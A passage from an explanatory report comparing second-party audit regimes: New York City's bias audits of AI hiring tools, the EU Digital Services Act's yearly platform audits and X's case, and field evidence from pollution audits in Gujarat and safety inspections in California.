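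An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the tool or in the employer's results. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. These are therefore second-party audits, despite the independence requirement, and studies of air pollution have found outside auditors reporting false data. The law is also vague about what the auditor must examine. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the audit could cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or part of it.

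The employer must post a summary of the latest audit results in the jobs section of its website, along with the date it first used the tool. It must also tell candidates that it will use a tool, which characteristics the tool assesses, and how to ask for a different selection process. As Wright and colleagues point out, the employer can refuse such a request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree, although lawyers sometimes call the provision a right to opt out. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether violations are counted by tool, job advertisement or applicant, so the maximum fine is unclear. If they are counted by tool, an employer could pay at most $547,500 a year for each tool.

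### The impact ratio

The central figure in a New York bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group and for each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose that 200 men and 180 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 60/200 = 0.30 for men and 36/180 = 0.20 for women. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the men's is 1 and the women's is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The tool would have had to select eight more women to reach 0.8. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median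 for the whole sample.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.1, complies if it publishes the figure. The law doesn't require the employer to fix the tool or stop using it, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's theory was that job seekers would avoid employers with bad figures, and that employers would then demand fairer tools from vendors. Illinois regulates more directly. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the state's Human Rights Act have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

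The ratio does not measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. Choosing applicants by lottery would produce a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. A low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination either, because the employer may be able to justify the criterion that produced it.

The audit also does not have to cover disability or age. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. Such a system could have impact ratios of 1 for every group that New York requires auditors to check.

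The ratio is unstable for small groups. Suppose the example above also included five Native American applicants, compared with a larger group that had a selection rate of 0.30. If the tool selects one of the five, their ratio is 0.67. If it selects two, their selection rate rises to 0.40, the highest of any group, and the larger group's ratio falls to 0.75. The city therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it means published audits often contain no figures for Indigenous applicants.

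Missing data causes a less obvious problem, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much this could matter. In the example, suppose that another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36/280, or about 0.13, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.43. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.62. (Both figures hold the men's rate at 0.30.)

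Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they examined lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where the audits disclosed how many applicants lacked this data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumption about those applicants. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the proportion fell to 28%.

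Another weakness of the ratio for scoring tools is its use of the median. An employer with a thousand applicants for ten places looks only at the top scores. Two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while one hardly appears among the top ten.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues looked for the audits in autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

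Wright and colleagues warn against reading this as a compliance rate of 5%. An employer that posted nothing may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have sent its notices by email, or put its audit somewhere on the site that the students didn't find. It may also have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have complied, but they can't calculate a violation rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

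The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The magazine publisher Consumer Reports wrote to the employers to check the results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law changed some behaviour. It is unclear whether that reduced discrimination, since human recruiters are biased too and nobody has to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

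The results in the published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have stopped using the tool.

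Employers had good reason to hide a bad result. The EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.67 as evidence, and losing a federal discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fine for not publishing. This doesn't prove that employers suppressed bad audits on a large scale, but suppression is more plausible than a market in which almost every tool passes.

More audits had been published by November 2024. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software probably falls outside the law, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure evasion.

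In this larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable to the nine in 386, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to count toward the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

The quality of the audits varied widely. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the law permits when an employer has too little real data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither audit measured how the tool treats real applicants. Auditors also disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate, so more than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out.

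Employers may also rely on pooled data from several companies that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same underlying results in the reports of different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, which used tools from HireVue. A reader of such a report often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted it. Past results were also hard to recover, because some employers posted each new audit at the old web address and overwrote the previous year's figures.

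### What the auditors ran into

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), was a project of the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Data & Society in the United States. The researchers interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They had sent 42 invitations, and not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part. Some of the researchers had already submitted comments on the city's draft rules.

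Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. Their biggest practical difficulty was getting data. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law doesn't require the vendor to hand them over. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said the team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Nondisclosure agreements between employers and vendors blocked other auditors' access to the data they wanted.

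Some of the data that auditors received was useless. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid auditors to infer such data. One client had no records of applicants' sex and proposed to assume that half were women, because about half of Americans are. Another kept no data on race or sex and believed this made bias impossible. The city also gave little guidance on which records to use. One auditor said anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's data that would give "stellar results".

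The auditors also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. Some advised their clients on reducing bias as well as auditing them, while others thought an auditor should only issue a verdict. Two other interviewees pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers called an audit independent when another department of the same company had done it. That is a first-party audit by any ordinary definition, and if the city accepts it, the independence requirement means very little.

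Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, credits the law with creating a standard test for auditors, and some auditors said that the work had led clients to think more carefully about how they used AI. These auditors sell such services, however, and two of them said that the wider advisory work paid better than the audits. Still, a company plausibly learns something when it has to write down for the first time which tools it uses and how.

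### How employers' discretion narrowed the law

People Groves interviewed said that large employers and software vendors lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. An early draft would have put duties on vendors, but the final law puts them only on employers. In the last round of public comments, in January 2023, civil society groups asked the city to drop the phrase "substantially assist" and warned that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the phrase, as industry groups wanted.

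The warning proved largely right. Whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision depends on how much weight the employer gives it, which is decided inside the company and can't be determined by examining the software. An employer can describe a score as one factor among several, and no applicant can contradict this. The law has no formal procedure for challenging the employer's view. Some employers may also have actually given the software less weight, which is arguably a benefit, but outsiders can't distinguish this from a change of wording.

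Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by their purpose, so that any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer used it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. The two ideas depend on each other. A register would help officials notice a missing audit only if they knew who should have filed one. Wright and colleagues also favour a minimum impact ratio. A minimum would give the audits consequences, but as long as employers can exempt themselves, it would also give those with the worst tools another reason to do so.

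### Enforcement by complaint

The DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Wright and colleagues note that the department could not open investigations on its own initiative or demand companies' internal records, and that job seekers could not sue under the law. To complain, a rejected applicant would have to know that the employer used a tool and how heavily it counted. The notice to candidates is supposed to disclose the tool's use, but employers send it only after deciding that the law applies to them. The employers with the most to hide were therefore the least likely to attract a complaint. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the DCWP when they published their study in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published theirs in 2025.

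In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the results. The Comptroller called the DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". State auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's hotline, with questions about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the DCWP.

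The State Comptroller's auditors also repeated the DCWP's review of 32 companies' published bias audits. They identified at least 17 potential problems, while the DCWP had identified one case of non-compliance. The problems were not proven violations, and the two bodies may have applied different standards. But the Comptroller's count deserves more trust, because the DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

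This comparison is useful because much of the earlier criticism came from researchers and campaigners who had wanted a stronger law, while the Comptroller reached a similar verdict by testing enforcement directly. Even a perfect review of those 32 audits would have covered only companies that had published something, so an employer that ignored the law altogether faced less scrutiny than one that posted a flawed report.

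It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the law and how much to the DCWP. Without any new powers, the department could have read the published audits more carefully and told the public more clearly how to complain. But Local Law 144 was never fully adversarial regulation, because it left the department dependent on employers and applicants for the evidence it needed to impose the law's penalties.

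The DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The last promise matters most, because officials could see in a demonstration how much a score counts in practice. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement to follow, but the firm advises employers on compliance and so has some interest in predicting it.

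New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic and automated decision tools affect employees. The study could fill a gap, since Gerchick and colleagues found no audit devoted to promotion tools, which Local Law 144 also covers. But neither the study nor the DCWP's promises would change which tools need an audit or how good the results must be. In August 2026 the DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still invited the public to report employers that had used a tool without the required audit.

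## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

New York let employers decide whether its audit law applied to them, but under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, the regulator decides. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates any online platform or search engine that reaches about a tenth of the EU's population, or 45 million people, each month. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) lists services from Meta, Google and TikTok, the travel site Booking.com, and ChatGPT, which the Commission added as a search engine in August 2026. The EU's AI Act, which covers AI models themselves, is a separate law. The DSA combines a compulsory yearly audit with adversarial regulation, in which the Commission can demand information from the designated companies, investigate them and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

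### A self-assessment and a check on it

Article 34 of the DSA requires each designated company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The company must consider

- the spread of illegal content,
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression,
- harm to elections, public debate and public security, and
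- harm to public health, children and people's well-being, including gender-based violence.

The platform also has to examine how its own systems affect these risks, including its content moderation, its advertising and its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Article 35 then requires the platform to take effective measures against the risks. A video platform might find, for example, that its recommender leads teenagers from one extreme dieting video to the next. It would have to record that risk and act to reduce it, perhaps by changing the recommender.

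Under Article 37, the company hires an outside firm each year to check whether it has complied. The audit covers the risk duties and dozens of simpler ones, such as telling users why the company removed their posts. As in New York, these are second-party audits, because the company chooses and pays the auditor.

### How an audit works

In 2023 the Commission adopted detailed rules on how to conduct the audits, in a delegated regulation under the main law. The company picks an auditor and verifies its expertise and independence. The auditor cannot sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It also cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are much clearer than New York's, but an auditor still has a reason to please the company, which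 can hire a different auditor the next year.

The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor then looks for enough evidence to reach "reasonable assurance", which FTI Consulting, one of the auditors, defines as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee". The auditor can test the company's internal procedures, called controls, or test the results directly, which auditors call substantive testing. To check that a platform answers complaints promptly, for instance, an auditor could confirm that managers review late cases, or could measure the delays in a few hundred complaints. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulation also allows experiments on algorithms. The auditor must choose samples that minimise the risk of missing a breach, and the company may not interfere in the choice.

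For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why it could not reach a conclusion. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing companies. Google reports that in its second audit the accounting firm EY found its five services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations (94%), but a service that fails one obligation gets the same overall result as one that fails them all.

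The company has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a formal reply, called an audit implementation report. It must carry out the recommendations or explain why it won't and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and the reply within three months of receiving the audit, but can redact confidential passages. On paper, this process requires a response, unlike most voluntary audits, and the next year's audit serves as a follow-up.

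Outsiders have struggled to see what the companies black out. The Commission refused to release X's risk assessment, including the parts X had blacked out in the published version. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that the refusal was maladministration because the Commission had never assessed the document individually. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, the Commission did not follow the Ombudsman's recommendation to reconsider.

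### The published rounds

Large accounting firms do most of the audits. In the first round, published in late 2024, EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of the 19 services. FTI audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* points out that many of the accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms. Only X and AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, changed auditors for the second round.

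KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. KPMG conducted some of these audits, but readers can check its counts against the published reports.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
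| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The three shares for single duties add up to 100%, so they leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion. They also don't show the large changes, in both directions, on particular duties. Negative conclusions on rules for recommender systems fell to zero from between 13% and 25%, but those on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they had reported rose from 15% to 43%. That rise makes it less likely that the auditors had simply become more lenient overall.

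Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second, even though it kept the same auditor. KPMG's counting method may partly explain the change. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty within the article, so a single failure could count several times.

The third round was still coming out at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compared their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The pornography site Pornhub again refused to verify users' ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant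 for the second year in a row. An auditor can evidently hold its position against a client, but Pornhub did not change its product.

### Duties without an opinion

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry coalition called the European Contact Group. It advises auditors that, in many cases, they should not reach a conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), this left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok with no conclusions on their risk duties in the first round. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the main risk duties for about one service in six.

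Auditors who withhold an opinion say the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. This is not very convincing, because an auditor can test whether a platform's complaints form works without knowing what the Commission thinks of it. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Albert also cites doubts about whether the law allows auditors to withhold an opinion for the stated reason, but as of December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

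Firms differed in other ways when they audited similar duties, so a difference between two platforms' results may come from their auditors. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although it had found no breaches. KPMG reports that auditors had no consistent way of testing whether platforms protect children, since some examined controls, some examined results and some did both. X's two auditors, FTI and BDO, could not see the DSA's special data access procedure in use because no approved researcher had yet asked X for data. FTI graded it positive, while BDO graded it positive with comments.

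### X's auditors and the Commission

X, formerly Twitter, is the best test of these audits because one of its auditors gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating and later ruled on. The Commission opened its case in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings against X in July 2024. FTI finished its audit in August 2024. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which reported in September 2025. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA.

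The table compares FTI's report on X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), with BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) and the Commission's decision.

| Duty (article of the DSA) | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through design (25.1) | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
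| Keeping a public archive of advertisements (39.1–39.3) | Positive, with comments on two of three parts | No conclusion | Breach |
| Giving researchers access to public data (40.12) | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |
| Considering how its own systems affect risks (34.2) | Negative | No conclusion | No decision yet |
| Reducing the risks (35.1) | Negative | No conclusion | No decision yet |
| Protecting minors (28.1) | Negative | No breach found | Outside the case |

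FTI and the Commission both criticised X over deceptive design, but for different reasons. FTI said that the company had no established, repeatable way to look for manipulative features, while the Commission objected to a specific feature, the blue checkmark. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found this exposed users to scams, including impersonation. FTI's summary of its findings does not mention the checkmark as a deceptive design, and X could have adopted the training, focus groups and quality checks that FTI recommended while still selling the checkmark.

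FTI and the Commission disagreed about X's advertising archive. FTI concluded that the archive held all the information the law requires, and suggested improvements to the search function. The Commission concluded that the archive lacked essential data and that X had put up barriers to using it. The two also disagreed about researchers' access to data. FTI gave X a positive conclusion, while the Commission found that researchers could no longer get data independently and that X's application process was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

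FTI may have checked mainly that the archive and the application process existed, while the Commission asked what people could obtain through them. The published documents don't show whether this is what happened. FTI said it could collect less evidence because X treated some information as commercially or legally privileged. FTI's table of conclusions also shows signs of carelessness. It lists the duty to confirm receipt of a complaint twice, once with a negative conclusion and once with a positive one, presumably because someone copied the wrong text.

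The audit also found problems that the Commission had not ruled on. FTI reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems contributed to risks, and had not assessed the risks of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. Albert adds that X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data practices separately but failed to produce the assessment. FTI also reported that X relied on users to state their own ages, and that its compliance staff had trouble asserting their authority within the company. Four of FTI's negative conclusions concerned duties outside the Commission's case: two on transparency reports, one on explaining recommender systems and one on protecting minors. The audit covered far more duties than the Commission's investigation, but it was less reliable where the two can be compared.

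### X's reply and the new auditor

X fixed some of the problems FTI found. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X says it repaired faulty links on its contact pages and promises fuller figures on users' complaints. It refused to change how it treats accounts with many followers, arguing that their posts spread further and so need quicker moderation. It also rejected FTI's recommendations on assessing and reducing systemic risks. According to Albert, X argued that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

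The Commission did end up disagreeing with FTI about advertisements and researchers, which gives that argument some support. But the Commission was stricter than FTI on both issues, so their disagreement is a poor reason for doing less than FTI asked.

The DSA lets companies change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require it. Albert objects that BDO belonged to the European Contact Group, so X could expect it to stay silent on duties under investigation. BDO reached no conclusion on ten of these duties, including every duty for which the Commission fined X three months later, and it made no recommendations. In its reply, X (2025) had no measures to report and stressed that without those ten duties its overall result would have been "positive with comments".

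It isn't clear why BDO found no breach on protecting minors when FTI had found one a year earlier. X may have improved, or BDO may have applied an easier standard.

The Commission's decision gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for those two breaches. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that X will publish more information about advertisements and make the archive faster and easier to search. X will also give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop banning them from collecting the data with automated tools.

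X has six months to do this, until about mid-January 2027, and must then submit an outside audit of the changes. Unlike with the yearly audits, it will have to carry out every recommendation. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, advised that the audit arrangements, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient. The Commission still accepted the plan after clarifying several points.

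The Commission is also investigating X over sexual images of people that its chatbot, Grok, generated without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce. But according to Scott and Jahangir, X mostly treats the risk as coming from content made elsewhere.

### What the auditors don't test

Critics complain that the companies help set the standard for their own audits. BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting its duties and "developing benchmarks" where it needs them. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law themselves. Albert's example is the rule that a company must assess risks before launching a feature with a critical impact. KPMG, Deloitte and EY each advised a client to write a clearer policy on when the rule applies, but did not say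 that any particular launch should have had an assessment.

The auditors have some excuse, because the law doesn't define "critical impact" and there is no settled test for whether a company has done enough about a risk to elections. The Commission can help by issuing guidelines, as it did on protecting minors.

Weak sampling is another problem. Sekwenz and colleagues argue that auditors should examine samples of actual posts and have people with legal knowledge judge them. A sample taken before moderation shows what users upload, while one taken afterwards shows what the moderators missed. The sample must also suit the risk. If one post in a thousand is illegal, a random sample of 500 posts would contain no illegal ones about 61% of the time (0.999 to the 500th power), and an auditor could easily conclude that the platform was clean. A sample of 3,000 would miss them all about 5% of the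 time. For rarer material, auditors would do better to sample where they expect to find it, such as among posts that users have reported.

The DSA Observatory particularly criticizes how little information the audits provide about recommender systems. Auditors reached some negative conclusions on the recommender rules in the first round and none in the second, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because those rules only require companies to explain their recommenders and offer a version that doesn't profile the user. A company can accurately explain its algorithm even if the algorithm steers teenagers towards dieting videos. An auditor could test for this with only black-box access, by opening accounts with a stated age of 14, watching a few dieting videos and recording what the platform recommends next.

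In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned before the first reports appeared that traditional auditors would dominate the work and standardise it. Those firms did dominate it, and Albert found that nearly all the auditors of risk duties checked only procedures and paperwork. FTI, which audited X and is outside that group, was more willing to criticise its client, but it missed two of the three breaches that the Commission found. Its record therefore doesn't show that other outside firms will do better.

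### Audits as a record for regulators

Defenders can reply that the Commission decides whether a company broke the law, so an audit doesn't have to. The delegated regulation describes audits as a supervisory tool that helps assess compliance early on. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations by January 2026. Three of the investigations had ended, one with a fine and two with binding commitments. Auditors, by contrast, examine dozens of duties at every designated service each year. Even a mediocre audit could show officials where to look, as FTI's did on minors.

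The reports are also useful to the public. The DSA Observatory criticises companies' benchmarks but values their disclosure, because outsiders can now see what each platform counts as compliance. Its *DSA Audits* uses the reports to compare how platforms let influencers label paid posts. For example, FTI's audit found that X had no means of detecting unlabelled paid posts and relied on users to report them.

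This is a reasonable defence of audits in principle, but a weaker one of audits as they now work. Albert could not tell whether FTI's findings still informed the Commission's case against X. A mistaken positive conclusion could also hurt the Commission's case, since a company can quote it in its defence. Under the European Contact Group's advice, auditors stop adding to the record on a duty once the Commission starts investigating it, which is when officials could most use a second set of evidence.

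## Field experiments with pollution auditors and safety inspectors

In both New York and the EU, the audited company picks and pays its own auditor. That could explain why so many audits were favorable or left out the hard questions, but so could vague standards. Nobody has tested this by changing how auditors are paid under either law. Economists have run such a test on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment and two studies of government inspections provide much stronger causal evidence than anything available on AI.

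### Auditing factories in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and reports to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

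*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards that the court included. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, whereas the EU's later rules for platform audits allow ten. The board could also decertify auditors who filed false reports. But the factory still hired and paid the auditor, so these were second-party audits, although the paper's title calls them third-party.

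Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the required measurements. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review. Factory owners sued to have the scheme abolished because the board didn't follow up on the reports, but they lost.

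The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
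- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, where auditors didn't know that re-checks were possible. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with measurements of the same pollutants at the same outlets.

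The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, but 59% of the re-checks exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where a pass attracts little attention. The re-checks did not cluster there, which they would have done if factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply.

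| | Factory hired the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passes in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The last row is the researchers' measure of false reporting. Under the old system, 56% of the re-checks across all pollutants were within the legal limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The new system cut this gap by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just under the limit than the re-checks found.

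The re-checks also found more very low dust readings than auditors had reported under the old system, so some very clean factories had gone unrecognized. Perhaps writing down a reading just under the limit was cheaper than taking a sample.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the factories the researchers assigned them than at those they audited under the old system, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

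### From honest reports to cleaner factories

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was lower under the new system than under the old one by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. But re-check readings averaged 191 at factories that did not send their waste water elsewhere for further treatment, so even a large improvement could leave a factory far above the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

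Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because moderately dirty ones had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

The pollution result is less certain than the one on false reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect roughly in half. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings are real, because the same factories had bad records and high levels of other pollutants. The improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

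About 30% of the factories filed no audit in a typical year, and the new system barely changed that. Some had closed or weren't covered, but others chose to risk the penalty. Among the factories that did file, the drop in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the worst polluters under the old system avoided the audits, which would make the factories that filed look cleaner. New York's employers could avoid audits in a similar way.

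### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers in Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment, re-checks and bonuses together because they had too few factories to test each reform separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each one contributed, and it isn't proof that paying auditors from a central fund would be enough to fix AI audits.

Higher fees, re-checks and random assignment probably depend on one another to work. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-check can take the money and still file a false report. Re-checks are weaker if factories choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment removes that benefit, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work may still invent the readings.

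The bonuses started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution had been falling at the factories under the new system, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but something else may have changed at the start of that year.

The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years. In a permanent scheme, the people doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors, and would then need to be checked too.

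### Random safety inspections in California

Gujarat's reform worked by giving better information to a regulator that could already punish factories. The Californian evidence is about government inspections themselves.

The effects of inspections are hard to measure because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. One US federal programme picks workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Injury rates often fall after an unusually bad year, even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) therefore warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment.

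California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selects some of the workplaces it inspects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that were randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected.

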